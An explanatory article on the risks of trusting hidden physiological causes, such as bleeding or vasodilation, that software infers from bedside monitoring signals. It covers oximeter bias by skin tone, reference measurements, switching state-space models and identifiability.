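# Risks of trusting hidden drivers inferred from medical monitoring data

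## Hidden drivers in patient monitoring and how far they can be checked

Patient monitoring is the continuous recording of a patient's vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, so that staff can notice trouble early and treat it. Squara and Waldmann (2011) recall in *Toward Intelligent Hemodynamic Monitoring* that around 1980, heart rate was the only sign of the circulation that a machine could follow automatically and continuously without a tube in a blood vessel. Monitors now follow many more signals, and software has begun to report underlying conditions that no sensor recorded.

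Suppose that, a few hours after heart surgery, a patient's arterial pressure has drifted down for ten minutes and the heart is beating faster. The bedside screen shows both signals and, under them, the words "ongoing blood loss". An arterial catheter measured the pressure and chest electrodes picked up the heartbeat, but nothing measured the blood loss. A program inferred it as a cause that would explain the two signals, as research software for intensive care already does. A doctor who believes it may order a transfusion or call the surgeon. But pressure also falls when blood vessels relax or the heart muscle weakens, and extra fluid can harm a patient whose heart is failing.

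### Observables, latent states and hidden drivers

An observable is a quantity that a sensor or test records, such as arterial pressure or heart rate. A latent state is an unrecorded condition of the patient, such as blood volume, that a model estimates from observables. A hidden driver is an unrecorded cause of change in a latent state, such as bleeding, which lowers blood volume, a meal, which raises blood sugar, or the effect of a drug.

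A state-space model ties these together in two equations, one for how the latent state changes and one for how it produces the observables:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

y(t) = C x(t) + noise

Here x is the latent state at time t, u is the hidden driver and y is the observables. A sets how much of the state carries over to the next moment, B sets how strongly the driver acts on the state, and C sets how the state affects the observables. The first noise term covers changes in the body that the model leaves out, and the second covers sensor errors.

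As a simple example of running these equations backwards, let x be the change in blood volume in millilitres, u the bleeding in millilitres per minute and y the change in arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), with one step per minute and no noise. Blood that stays in the vessels is still there a minute later, so A is 1. Each millilitre lost reduces the volume by one, so B is −1. Suppose C is 0.02, so that every 50 ml lost lowers the pressure by 1 mmHg. If the pressure then falls by 1 mmHg a minute, the patient must be losing 50 ml a minute. But if C for this patient is really 0.01, the same fall in pressure implies a loss of 100 ml a minute. The monitor recorded the pressure but not the bleeding, so the answer depends on the assumed C as much as on the pressure. Bleeding is even harder to infer in a real patient, because the heart speeds up and the vessels tighten to hold the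 pressure steady as blood is lost.

### How well clinicians estimate hidden states unaided

Doctors were inferring hidden drivers from what they could observe long before software did. For example, a basic bedside monitor does not show cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute. So an intensive care doctor looks at the blood pressure and heart rate, feels whether the feet are cold, presses on the skin to see how fast the colour returns, and judges whether the heart is pumping enough. The doctor then uses that judgement to decide on fluids and heart drugs.

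Perel, Saugel and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of advanced monitoring on hemodynamic management in critically ill patients*, compared physicians' expectations with measurements. Before starting advanced monitoring on a patient as part of ordinary care, physicians in seven European countries wrote down what they expected it to show. Across 315 questionnaires on 206 patients, they underestimated cardiac output by an average of 1.54 litres a minute. A healthy adult at rest pumps roughly five. The 95% limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from 5.77 litres too low to 2.69 litres too high. In 54% of cases, physicians underestimated the output by more than 20%, which is about the error that Squara and Waldmann consider tolerable in a cardiac output monitor.

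Once they had the measurements, 33% of the physicians changed their decision about fluids and 22% changed their decision about inotropes, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. The new decisions were not necessarily better. The doctors also already wanted a closer look at these patients, so these were presumably not the easy cases.

Selection matters less in a Dutch cohort of acutely admitted intensive care patients, because the researchers enrolled them consecutively. In *A Bayesian Network Analysis of the Diagnostic Process and its Accuracy*, Kaufmann, Castela Forte and colleagues (2019) had a student or a physician examine each patient and rate the heart's function before an ultrasound scan measured the cardiac index, which is cardiac output divided by body surface area. Physicians had examined 214 of the 783 patients with a valid scan. They correctly identified 39% of the patients with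 a low index and 74% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 61%. Those figures imply that a little over a third of these patients had a low index, so rating every patient "not low" would have been about as accurate.

Kaufmann and colleagues also modelled which cues the ratings depended on. Only two of 14 bedside variables had a direct link to the rating. One was slow return of colour to the skin, or mottling, and the other was whether the patient was receiving noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. For a ventilated patient, the probability of a "reasonable" or "good" rating was 0.91 without the drug and 0.63 with it. A colleague had already decided to give the noradrenaline, so part of what looks like a judgement of the heart may reflect that colleague's earlier judgement.

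A program would not have to be very good to improve on this, but showing that a given program does requires something to compare it with. Nobody would know how far off these doctors were without the catheter and the ultrasound probe.

### Four degrees of checkability

A reference measurement is an independent, more direct measurement that people can use to check an inference. Having one matters more than whether a number came from a sensor or a model, because sensor readings are also inferences.

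Hidden quantities differ a good deal in how far they can be checked. For some, such as the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, hospitals routinely use a reference measurement. Cardiac output also has one, but it is invasive and most patients never get it. Bleeding can usually be confirmed only later or in part. Autonomic tone and consciousness have no direct reference measurement.

Saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, that is carrying it. The pulse oximeter, the familiar clip on the finger, never touches blood. It passes light of two wavelengths, 660 and 940 nanometres, through the finger and records how much comes out. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs the two differently from haemoglobin without it. For each wavelength the device divides the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then takes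 a ratio:

R = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) / (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀)

A stored calibration curve converts R to a saturation. Manufacturers derive the curve from measurements on volunteers who breathe low-oxygen air while researchers sample their arterial blood. In the notation above, the light is y, the saturation is x, and the curve corresponds to C. In its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is careful to say that the oximeter "estimates" the oxygen in arterial blood.

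The curve is valid only when its assumptions are met. An oximeter that uses two wavelengths cannot distinguish haemoglobin carrying oxygen from haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide, so a person with carbon monoxide poisoning can have a normal reading despite a life-threatening lack of oxygen. The 2026 review *Pulse Oximetry* advises staff to confirm a doubtful reading with a blood gas test or a co-oximeter, a laboratory instrument that can distinguish the forms of haemoglobin.

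### What blood tests revealed about oximeters and skin tone

The same blood test exposed a more common error. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. They tested them on 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units. Staff were already drawing arterial blood, on average about six times per patient in the 24 hours of the study, and they recorded the oximeter readings just before each sample. The study measured skin tone with a handheld spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity or a colour chart.

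The researchers found from 11,018 paired readings that, at the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on a typical dark-skinned patient than on a typical light-skinned one. This small difference matters because the health service had told home users to seek help at a reading of 94% or below, and most of the low saturations in the study were between 88% and 92%, close enough for a small shift to put many readings above that threshold. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time in patients with lighter skin, depending on the model, and between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time in patients with darker skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin, as expected when readings are too high.

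*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* offers a plausible mechanism for the bias, based on experiments on live pigs. Pigment weakens the change in red light absorption that accompanies a change in saturation, so the oximeter's output changes less than the saturation does. Clinical studies do not fully agree. Martin and colleagues cite one earlier study of 394 intensive care patients that found greater bias in darker skin and another of 400 hospital patients that found no effect, though both judged skin tone by eye. Their own subjects were critically ill, and such patients often have poor blood flow to the fingers, which makes the bias worse. They did not test the oximeters that hospitals use.

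Reports of the problem go back four decades, so being able to check for an error does not mean that anyone acts on it quickly. The international standard for oximeters requires data from only ten people, sets no requirement on skin tone and relies on a single measure of average error. Martin and colleagues found that this measure barely changed with skin tone, even where the rate of missed cases multiplied. The FDA's draft guidance recommends at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones, but it would still allow a difference of 1.5 points across a wide span of skin tone, which is at the upper end of what the English study found. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and the agency had made finishing it a second-tier priority for the coming year. The error can be debated at all only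 because arterial samples exist to compare with the readings, since a reading of 95% looks the same on the screen whether the true figure is 95% or 91%.

Such errors can also carry over into models of the circulation. When a model lacks an input, one remedy Squara and Waldmann describe is to substitute a proxy, an observable that usually moves with the missing quantity, such as the oximeter's reading in place of arterial saturation. A program that makes this substitution also takes on the oximeter's bias.

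### Where the reference is invasive, late or missing

Thermodilution is the usual reference for cardiac output. A clinician injects cold fluid into a vein, and a sensor at the tip of an arterial catheter records the dip in temperature as the fluid passes (Monnet and Teboul, 2017, *Transpulmonary thermodilution*). Faster blood flow makes the dip smaller and shorter, so the flow can be calculated from the area under the temperature curve. This is also an inference, but it relies on different physics from a pressure-based estimate, so the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.

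An older version of the method uses a catheter in the pulmonary artery, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, cause clots or infection and, rarely, tear the artery. *Feasibility of estimating cardiac indices using cardiac surgery anesthesia records* (Balczewski, Mentz and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about a third of adults who have heart surgery in the United States get one. Of 24,726 eligible operations at seven hospitals, 7,169 had a thermodilution value, and the researchers used nearly 6,000 of those to test four formulas that need only routine blood pressure, with or without heart rate. The best formula multiplies heart rate by the difference between systolic and diastolic pressure (the peak and the trough of each beat), then divides by the sum of the two pressures and by body surface area.

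With adjustment for age, heart function, drugs and much else, the formulas had an average error of 15 to 17%. That is respectable, since two thermodilution readings have to differ by 20 to 26% before doctors take the change as real. Yet the best formula detected only 62% of low values before the patient went on the heart-lung machine and 31% afterwards. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, stayed below 0.3 for all four formulas. The estimates ran too high when the true index was low and too low when it was high, which hides the patients staff most need to find. The five oximeters showed the same pattern, and they too missed many cases despite a modest average error.

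Commercial monitors can also fail when compared with a reference method. *Continuous Estimation of Cardiac Output in Critical Care* (2020), a small study of a device that estimates cardiac output from the travel time of the pulse wave, found unacceptable agreement with thermodilution in patients with sepsis, those with multiple injuries and the rest. The device also failed to track changes in output. Continuous monitoring adds another difficulty because tolerances accumulate. Squara and Waldmann give the example of a cardiac output monitor with tolerances of 20% for accuracy and 10% each for linearity and stability, plus a five-minute delay. Such a monitor could completely miss a temporary 30% fall in output.

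A surgeon who reopens the chest can see whether a vessel is leaking, but other checks for bleeding are less complete or slower. Drains collect some of the blood but miss what pools in the chest or abdomen, and the haemoglobin concentration drops only once fluid has diluted the remaining blood. It may therefore take two hours to find out whether an alert was correct. Staff will probably give fluid or blood in the meantime, and a recovery in blood pressure is then weak evidence that the patient was bleeding, since fluid can also raise the pressure of a patient who wasn't.

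The closest thing to a reference for consciousness is asking the patient to squeeze a hand. This fails once an anaesthetist has paralysed the muscles, which is one of the situations where doctors use consciousness indices, numbers that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity. Autonomic tone, the activity of the nerves that adjust the heart and blood vessels without conscious control, is no easier to check. A researcher can record from a single such nerve with a fine needle electrode, but few wards could do this. Most software relies on proxies such as the variation in time between heartbeats, which also changes with breathing. Comparing proxies is sometimes useful, but two that are both derived from the heartbeat can agree and still be wrong.

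## How software infers a hidden driver from bedside signals

In the worked example, a fall in pressure implied a rate of bleeding only after someone assumed a value for C. Real programs need many more assumptions, and the programs differ mainly in where those assumptions come from. Some use equations that physiologists have developed for the circulation. Others use a catalogue of events, such as a loose probe or a slowing heart, with typical traces that clinicians have labelled. A newer group learns the hidden variable from the recordings, and a person decides afterwards what it represents.

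### Inverting a model of the circulation

Some commercial monitors already estimate cardiac output from the shape of the arterial pulse, using a simple model of the vessels. Baum, Adam and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Estimation of Cardiovascular State from Arterial Blood Pressure Recordings*, describe earlier minimally invasive estimates as unreliable because the methods had to trade accuracy against time resolution. Many models also use values from a "typical" patient, which works badly on a children's ward, where patients can weigh anywhere from 3 to 60 kg.

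*iCVS* (Ravid Tannenbaum, Gottesman and colleagues, 2023) presents research software that fits these values to each patient instead. The software needs the patient's age and weight, and the continuous arterial and venous pressure traces that catheters commonly record in intensive care.

The program first reduces the two traces to five quantities: mean arterial pressure, mean venous pressure, heart rate, pulse pressure (the difference between the peak and the trough of each beat) and peripheral resistance (how strongly the small vessels oppose the flow). The developers call all five inputs to the model observables, but no sensor recorded the resistance. An older algorithm infers it from the shape of the pulse, assuming that the heart ejects blood at a constant rate during each beat, and yields only a relative value.

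The model treats the circulation as a loop with one pump, one set of arteries, one set of veins and a single resistance between them. The hidden driver is I_ex, the net flow of fluid into the circulation. It is positive when a nurse gives fluid and negative when the patient bleeds. Nobody can measure the blood volumes at the bedside, so the developers rewrote the balance of volumes in terms of pressures:

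I_ex = Cₐ × (rate of change of arterial pressure) + Cᵥ × (rate of change of venous pressure) − ΔV × (rate of change of S)

Cₐ and Cᵥ are compliances, the extra millilitres of blood that the arteries and veins hold for each additional mmHg of pressure. S is the activity of the autonomic nerves on a scale from 0 to 1. ΔV is the volume of blood that the veins can squeeze back into use as S goes from 0 to 1. This squeeze helps to hide a bleed, so the last term corrects for it.

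The developers also simulated a newborn, with Cₐ at 0.45, Cᵥ at 10 and ΔV at 65 ml. Suppose this baby's arterial pressure falls by 2 mmHg over five minutes, while venous pressure falls by 0.2 mmHg and S rises by 0.05. The three terms are −0.9, −2 and −3.25 ml, which add up to a loss of about 6 ml. More than half of this comes from the nerve term, and no sensor records nerve activity.

The program infers S indirectly. Part of S comes from the baroreflex, which raises it when arterial pressure drops below the patient's set point. Another part comes from influences that do not depend on the pressure, such as pain, agitation or some drugs. The same S that acts on the veins must also account for the heart rate, the strength of the heartbeat and part of the resistance. This makes it feasible to fit 15 hidden parameters to five observables, because a value of S that suited the veins but implied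 the wrong heart rate would fit badly.

For each 300-second segment, an optimiser searches for the 15 parameter values that give the smallest total mismatch between the equations and the observables. It keeps every parameter within a plausible range, which for several depends on the child's age. For seven parameters that should change slowly, it also penalises jumps from earlier segments. The developers chose how much each mismatch counts toward the total.

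Three of the results relate to shock, in which the circulation fails to deliver enough oxygen. A negative I_ex suggests that blood volume is shrinking. A negative value of the parameter M_SVR means that the vessels have relaxed for reasons other than nerve signals, as they do in severe infection, which is called distributive shock. A fall in the heart's maximal contractility, the strongest squeeze it can produce, suggests that the heart is failing.

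### What iCVS found in ten children

Ravid Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the program on recordings from 10 critically ill children, from newborns to a 60 kg adolescent. At least two expert clinicians had labelled each child's condition, using recorded blood loss, drugs and test results where available. The reference for bleeding was therefore partly measured, but for relaxed vessels it was mostly expert opinion.

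Relative volume change averaged −0.016 per minute in the children with documented bleeding and 0.0003 in the others (p = 0.026). This measure is I_ex divided by ΔV, so −0.016 would mean a loss of about 1 ml a minute in the artificial newborn. The difference in vessel tone was less clear. M_SVR averaged −0.43 in the children whom experts had identified as having distributive shock and −0.07 in the rest (p = 0.077). The developers suggest that the vessel-tightening drugs these children were already receiving had partly cancelled the effect.

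Two cases are more informative than the averages. One newborn was bleeding after heart surgery, but the heart rate did not rise, for unknown reasons. A simple rule based on low pressure and a fast heart rate would have missed the bleeding, but the program still gave a negative I_ex. Another newborn had massive bleeding and a weak heart, and was so unstable that the team opened the chest in the intensive care unit. The bleeding stopped and the heart improved, and the estimates of both changed accordingly. About ten minutes later, one estimate of contractility jumped to 3,763 mmHg, compared with 800 in the artificial newborn. The developers left this value off the graph and suggest that a dose of a heart drug may have caused the jump.

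Ten children are too few to estimate how often the program would be wrong. The developers also analysed only 25-minute windows in which nobody gave a rapid infusion of fluid, either during the window or in the 15 minutes before and after it. On a real ward, staff often give fluid while a patient is bleeding.

The fitted model reproduced the heart rate, resistance and pulse pressure closely, with correlations of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. This is only limited evidence that its I_ex is right, because the optimiser chose the parameters to match those same signals. A model with 15 adjustable values can fit the data well with the wrong I_ex, and a different set of values might fit equally well. The developers acknowledge some of this ambiguity. When they restarted the search from different random points, the estimates for the bleeding newborn changed, although I_ex was negative on average in every run.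 Fitting one segment from several starting points took six to eight minutes, which is too slow for a patient whose condition changes within five minutes, though the developers expect better code and hardware to shorten this.

The model omits several factors that matter in intensive care, including the pressure from a ventilator, fluid around the heart and leaky capillaries. It also uses venous pressure as a proxy for the pressure that fills the heart, which is less accurate in patients with a narrowed valve or high pressure in the lungs. The developers have not yet set a value of I_ex at which an alarm should sound, and want a larger, prospective study before they do.

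### Switching between named explanations

Traces also change for reasons unrelated to the patient's circulation. When a nurse draws blood from a premature baby's arterial line, a saline pump pushes against the pressure sensor. The displayed blood pressure climbs steadily, and the heart rate, which comes from the same sensor, disappears. A program that modeled only the heart and blood vessels would interpret the pump's effects as changes in the baby's physiology.

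In 2009, Quinn, Williams and McIntosh, in *Factorial Switching Linear Dynamical Systems applied to Physiological Condition Monitoring*, dealt with this by letting the model switch between explanations. They began with the two state-space equations and allowed every term to depend on a switch, s:

x(t) = A(s) x(t−1) + d(s) + noise

y(t) = C(s) x(t) + noise

The switch is a combination of on/off factors, such as "blood sample" or "incubator open". The drift d(s) replaces the earlier B u. The observables are second-by-second readings of heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and of the incubator's temperature and humidity.

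Every second, the program predicts the next reading, then uses the actual reading to correct the prediction. Suppose it predicts a heart rate of 150 with a variance of 4, and the sensor's noise has a variance of 1. The reading gets a weight of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, known as the Kalman gain. If the reading is 140, the new estimate is 150 − 0.8 × (150 − 140) = 142. If the sensor has stopped recording the heart rate, C, the factor that relates the heart rate to the reading, is 0, and so is the gain. The estimate follows the prediction alone, and its uncertainty grows until it levels off.

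The program predicts the reading under different settings of the switch and compares how well each prediction matched. Bradycardia, a slowing of the heart, is common in premature babies but brief. If its probability before the reading was 1%, and a reading of 140 is 10,000 times as likely under the bradycardia pattern as under the stable one, its probability rises to 99%. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Computing the posterior exactly would require tracking every possible history of the switch, and the number of histories multiplies each second, so Quinn and colleagues used an approximation.

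Inferring the right factor depends largely on describing each one so that nothing else resembles it. A temperature probe that has come loose cools towards the temperature of the incubator air, always at about the same rate, because the rate depends on the probe. A baby who is getting cold need not cool at that rate. The researchers also ranked the factors, so that when a blood sample and a bradycardia coincide, the blood sample alone determines the heart rate reading. This ranking let them train each factor separately, without examples of every combination.

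No list of factors can cover everything that might disturb a premature baby's readings, such as an infection, a drug, a change of linen or even a camera flash. The researchers therefore added an "X-factor", which has the same dynamics as the stable state but with 20% more variance in its random changes. It takes over when the readings are too erratic for the stable state and match none of the named factors. When the X-factor is on, the program has detected a change but has not identified its cause.

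### How well the switching model worked

Quinn and colleagues tested the model on 24 hours of recordings from each of 15 babies in Edinburgh who were born three to four months early. Two clinical experts marked when each factor was present. The researchers trained the model on ten babies at a time, gave it half an hour of normal readings from each of the other five, and then tested it on those five.

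The model's area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it gives a higher score to a moment when the factor is present than to one when it is absent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.96 for blood samples, 0.88 for bradycardia, 0.87 for an open incubator and 0.77 for a disconnected temperature probe. The model did worst on the probe partly because it eventually mistook long disconnections for normal readings.

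Bradycardia took up only 161 minutes of the 360 hours, so even with an AUC of 0.88, the model produced mostly false detections at the threshold where both error rates were equal. It missed a quarter of the bradycardia and wrongly flagged a quarter of the remaining time, which is roughly 90 hours of false detections for two hours of real ones. A hospital could choose a stricter threshold, but the model would then miss more episodes.

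The X-factor did less well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.74 depending on how many named factors the model included. It often detected unusual episodes late, because their start can look ordinary until more data arrive. The experts had marked 32 hours of abnormal readings that fitted none of the named patterns, far more than they marked as bradycardia. A program without an X-factor would have had to assign those hours to the stable state or to one of its named causes.

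The model is most obviously useful when the readings are false. Once it detects that a blood sample is being taken, it stops treating the rising pressure as the baby's own and carries forward its earlier estimate of the baby's pressure with a wider margin of error. Staff can also easily confirm many of these hidden drivers by checking whether the incubator is open or the probe has come off.

### Learning the hidden variable from data

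Writing equations or labelling events takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have also tried to learn hidden variables directly from recordings. One common tool is the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns the signals into probabilities for a few hidden numbers and a decoder network is trained to rebuild the signals from those numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the encoder when its probabilities stray too far from a simple default distribution. A version for time series adds a network with memory, so the hidden numbers can evolve from one moment to the next. The encoder's probabilities are again an approximate posterior. Training does not require any hidden number to correspond to blood volume or any other physiological quantity.

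Su, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Switching State Space Modeling via Constrained Inference for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, looked for hidden states that clinicians could interpret. They first trained a neural network (the "teacher") to predict a clinical outcome. They then trained a hidden Markov model (the "student"), which moves between a limited number of states, and constrained it to resemble the teacher. On two clinical datasets, the student predicted about as well as leading neural networks, and the researchers describe its states as clinically meaningful. But because the teacher was trained to predict one outcome, the student's states will tend to reflect whatever predicts that outcome, which may or may not be something a doctor could treat.

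Other models look for hidden trajectories that patients share. Lerner, Feydy and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable latent structure discovery for interpretable forecasting in clinical time series*, fitted such "latent pathways" to the blood pressure, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and noradrenaline dose records of 1,008 patients with septic shock. For forecasts up to six days ahead, adding the pathways reduced the typical error for creatinine from 1.17 to 0.95 on a standardised scale. The researchers note that a pathway might correspond to a disease process, such as sepsis from a lung infection, or to a way of treating patients, such as gradually withdrawing noradrenaline. Better forecasts do not show which it is. The researchers also caution that an arrow between two variables in their model does not by itself imply a cause. Their proofs do not show that the data determine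 all the pathway parameters together.

### Recovering a mother's breathing from fetal heart recordings

The true hidden driver is rarely known, which makes the benchmark in *Recurrences reveal shared causal drivers of complex time series* (Gilpin, 2024) especially useful. Gilpin's method, SHREC, takes several signals that respond to the same unseen driver and tries to reconstruct how that driver changed over time. It uses a theorem about recurrences, moments when a signal returns to an earlier pattern. Under certain conditions, if a responding system is in the same state at two times, the driver must also have been in the same state at both.

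The method first describes each moment in a signal by its current value and several earlier ones, so that a rising 70 does not count as the same state as a falling 70. It then measures the distance d between every pair of moments i and j, and converts it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

A(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρ(i)) / σ(i))

Here ρ(i) is the distance from moment i to its nearest neighbour, and σ(i) adjusts the scale to how crowded the neighbourhood is. The method averages these similarities over all the signals to build a network in which moments that are alike in many signals are strongly linked. It then gives each moment a number so that strongly linked moments get similar numbers. These numbers are an eigenvector of the network's Laplacian matrix. In time order, they are the estimate of the driver.

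For the medical test, Gilpin used 24 electrocardiogram signals from a fetal recording, each with 3,000 time points. The hidden driver was the mother's breathing, which a sensor had recorded but Gilpin withheld from SHREC. Gilpin then compared SHREC's reconstruction with the recorded breathing, and did the same for 13 other methods, including averaging, Kalman filters and a recurrent variational autoencoder called LFADS. Across this test and three others, on turbulence, gene activity and lake plankton, SHREC was consistently among the best methods and roughly matched the neural networks. Gilpin tuned the competing methods on separate data but did not tune SHREC.

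So software can recover a real hidden driver from physiological signals without a model of the body. The test was fairly forgiving, though. Breathing is rhythmic, and every method did worse on irregular drivers. The scoring also allowed for delays by sliding each reconstruction along the recording, up to 30% of its length, and keeping the best match. A reconstruction with the right shape but the wrong timing could therefore score well.

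SHREC also needs the driver to keep returning to earlier states, and a patient who bleeds once after surgery provides few such repeats. The curve it produces has no units and would be equally valid upside down, so the curve alone cannot show when the mother was breathing in. More generally, Gilpin points out that without an intervention, nobody can distinguish between possible drivers that would affect the signals in the same way.

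### Giving the fitted variable a clinical name

These methods produce a number, a probability or a curve rather than a diagnosis, and someone then attaches a clinical name to it. The name is an extra claim about the patient, and it can be wrong even when the model fits well. Gilpin could call the driver "breathing" because a sensor had recorded the breathing. Without that recording, the same curve would have been an unexplained rhythm shared by the signals.

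*STREAM* (Namvar, Ram and colleagues, 2026), a program for tracking intensive care patients, finds five recurring states in 26 routine measurements from 158,294 admissions. The researchers numbered the states instead of naming them, but they describe State 5 as reflecting multi-organ failure, which goes further than the data support. Of the patients who entered State 5 at any time, 5.2% died in intensive care, about the same as the 5.4% in the whole group. This is hard to reconcile with multi-organ failure as doctors normally use the term, since it is often fatal. The states can still be useful for prediction. A model whose inputs included features derived from them ranked patients by risk of death with an AUC of 0.86 eight hours after admission, and 0.80 on another hospital's data.

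A hidden driver's name can also come from the rule researchers used to label the training data. In *A Hierarchical Switching Linear Dynamical System Applied to the Detection of Sepsis*, Stanculescu, Williams and Freer extended the premature-baby model with a higher-level switch that controls how often bradycardias and drops in oxygen saturation occur. They named its two settings "sepsis" and "normal". Earlier detection would help because a laboratory can take up to a day to confirm a bloodstream infection. But the records gave the time of each positive blood test, not when the infection began, so the researchers labelled the six hours before the test as sepsis and left the 12 hours before that unlabelled.

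The babies in the comparison group had gone three days without anyone suspecting sepsis or sending blood to the laboratory. Stanculescu and colleagues were therefore separating babies about to test positive from babies nobody was worried about. A baby deteriorating for some other reason belonged to neither group. The switch might well turn on for that baby too, and "unwell" would then be a more accurate name for it than "sepsis".

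The definition of I_ex is broader than its name. Ravid Tannenbaum and colleagues define it as the change in volume within the vessels, and they list capillary leak and severe dehydration alongside bleeding as causes of a negative value. Capillary leak is common after heart surgery, and reopening the chest does not treat it. Staff can also wrongly rule out bleeding. A patient who loses 50 ml of blood a minute while receiving 50 ml of fluid a minute has an I_ex of zero, so the program could be exactly right about the volume while the patient continued to bleed. If the model is correct, a negative I_ex means the circulation is losing fluid, but staff need evidence from outside the model, such as fresh blood in the drains or a falling haemoglobin, before calling it "ongoing blood loss".

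## Why one set of signals can fit several hidden explanations

Even when everyone agrees on what a hidden variable represents, the signals may fit several different values of it. A program that reports only one of them is then making a choice that the data did not make. One equation for the circulation is enough to show this. Blood flows from the arteries to the veins against the resistance of the small vessels, and on average:

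arterial pressure − venous pressure = cardiac output × resistance

Suppose the heart pumps 5 litres a minute against a resistance of 17 mmHg per litre per minute, which gives a pressure difference of 85 mmHg. The difference then falls to 51 mmHg. If the patient is bleeding, less blood returns to the heart, and the output may have dropped to 3 litres a minute while the resistance stayed the same (3 × 17 = 51). If the vessels have relaxed (vasodilation), the resistance may have dropped to 10.2 while the output stayed the same (5 × 10.2 = 51). Any combination in between that multiplies to 51 also fits, such as an output of 4 and a resistance of 12.75.

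The bleeding patient needs blood and perhaps surgery, while the other patient may need a drug that narrows the blood vessels. That drug would also raise the bleeding patient's blood pressure, but it would not replace the lost blood.

Guessing the most common cause of low blood pressure would not help much. In *Deep learning model to identify and validate hypotension endotypes*, researchers used software to sort the low-pressure readings of 871 surgical patients into four groups, which they labelled by their typical features. Vasodilation accounted for 35% of the readings, low blood volume for 32%, a weak heart for 22% and a slow heartbeat for 11%.

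### Structural and practical identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if any two models that fit the same data under the stated assumptions must agree on its value. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) express this in terms of a model's parameters, requiring each set of parameter values to imply a different probability distribution for the data. If two sets imply the same distribution, the data cannot distinguish between them.

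A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine its value. Cardiac output is not structurally identifiable in the example above. Even a perfect pressure sensor taking a thousand readings a second would reveal only the product of output and resistance, not the value of either one.

Practical identifiability depends on the data available. Preston and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is 1 + 1/θ. Every value of θ gives a different output, so θ is structurally identifiable. When θ goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the output drops from 11 to 6, which almost any sensor would detect. But when θ goes from 100 to 200, the output drops only from 1.01 to 1.005, and a little noise would hide the change.

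More readings or a better sensor can solve a practical problem but not a structural one. *Structural Identifiability of Dynamic Systems Biology Models* warns that researchers who confuse the two may run new experiments for nothing. A structural analysis gives a yes or a no, while a practical one gives a numerical result, usually a confidence interval, as *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori* explains.

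*Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) reports that many cardiovascular models pass the structural test but fail the practical one. They may have hundreds of parameters and only a few signals to constrain them. *CardioFit* (2025) describes a tool that fits models of the heart cell's electrical pulse. Repeated fits to the same recordings all matched the data well but gave very different values for several parameters. An error in one parameter can make up for an error in another. Adding recordings at other heart rates tended to reduce the spread for at least some parameters.

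### What heart rate, pulse pressure and venous pressure add

A bedside monitor shows other signals besides the pressure difference, and these can narrow the choice of explanations. Pulse pressure is the most useful in this example. Ravid Tannenbaum and colleagues use the approximation that the volume the heart ejects per beat equals the pulse pressure times the compliance of the arteries. Cardiac output is that volume times the heart rate. If the compliance stays the same, clinicians can therefore estimate the relative change in output from the pulse pressure and heart rate without knowing the compliance.

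Suppose the heart rate was 80 and the pulse pressure 50 mmHg before the fall, and the heart rate is now 100. If the pulse pressure is now 24 mmHg, the output has changed by a factor of (100 × 24) / (80 × 50) = 0.6, from 5 litres to 3, which points to bleeding. If the pulse pressure is now 40 mmHg, the factor is 1 and the output is still 5 litres, which points to vasodilation.

This estimate assumes that arterial compliance stayed the same. If compliance had risen by two thirds, a pulse pressure of 24 mmHg would fit an unchanged output of 5 litres. Arteries stretch more easily at lower pressures, so part of an apparent fall in output could be a change in the arteries.

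A drop in output to 3 litres could also mean that the heart is failing. Venous pressure helps distinguish this from bleeding, because it tends to fall when a patient bleeds and to rise when blood backs up behind a weak heart.

In simulations by Ravid Tannenbaum and colleagues, heart rate rose with both blood loss and vasodilation, because the baroreflex responds to low arterial pressure whatever the cause. A fast heart rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish between the two, though it does rule out a slow heart rate as the cause of the low pressure.

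A normal heart rate does not rule out bleeding. *Scoping Review on True and Relative Bradycardia in Trauma* reports that the heart fails to speed up in almost a third of people who bleed. Long-term treatment with beta-blockers, which slow the heart, may also blunt the rise in heart rate that normally helps to maintain cardiac output, according to *The role of beta-blocker drugs in critically ill patients*. A program built on the assumption that bleeding makes the heart race would tend to favour some other cause in these patients.

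Vasopressors, drugs that tighten the vessels, can hide a fall in pressure. If the output drops to 3 litres while noradrenaline raises the resistance to 28.3, the pressure difference is still 85 mmHg. The body's own reflexes have a similar effect. Zenker, Rubin and Clermont (2007), in *From Inverse Problems in Mathematical Physiology to Quantitative Differential Diagnoses*, suggest that this is a general difficulty in physiology. The body keeps some quantities, including arterial pressure, steady by changing others, so a steady quantity gives little information about what has gone wrong.

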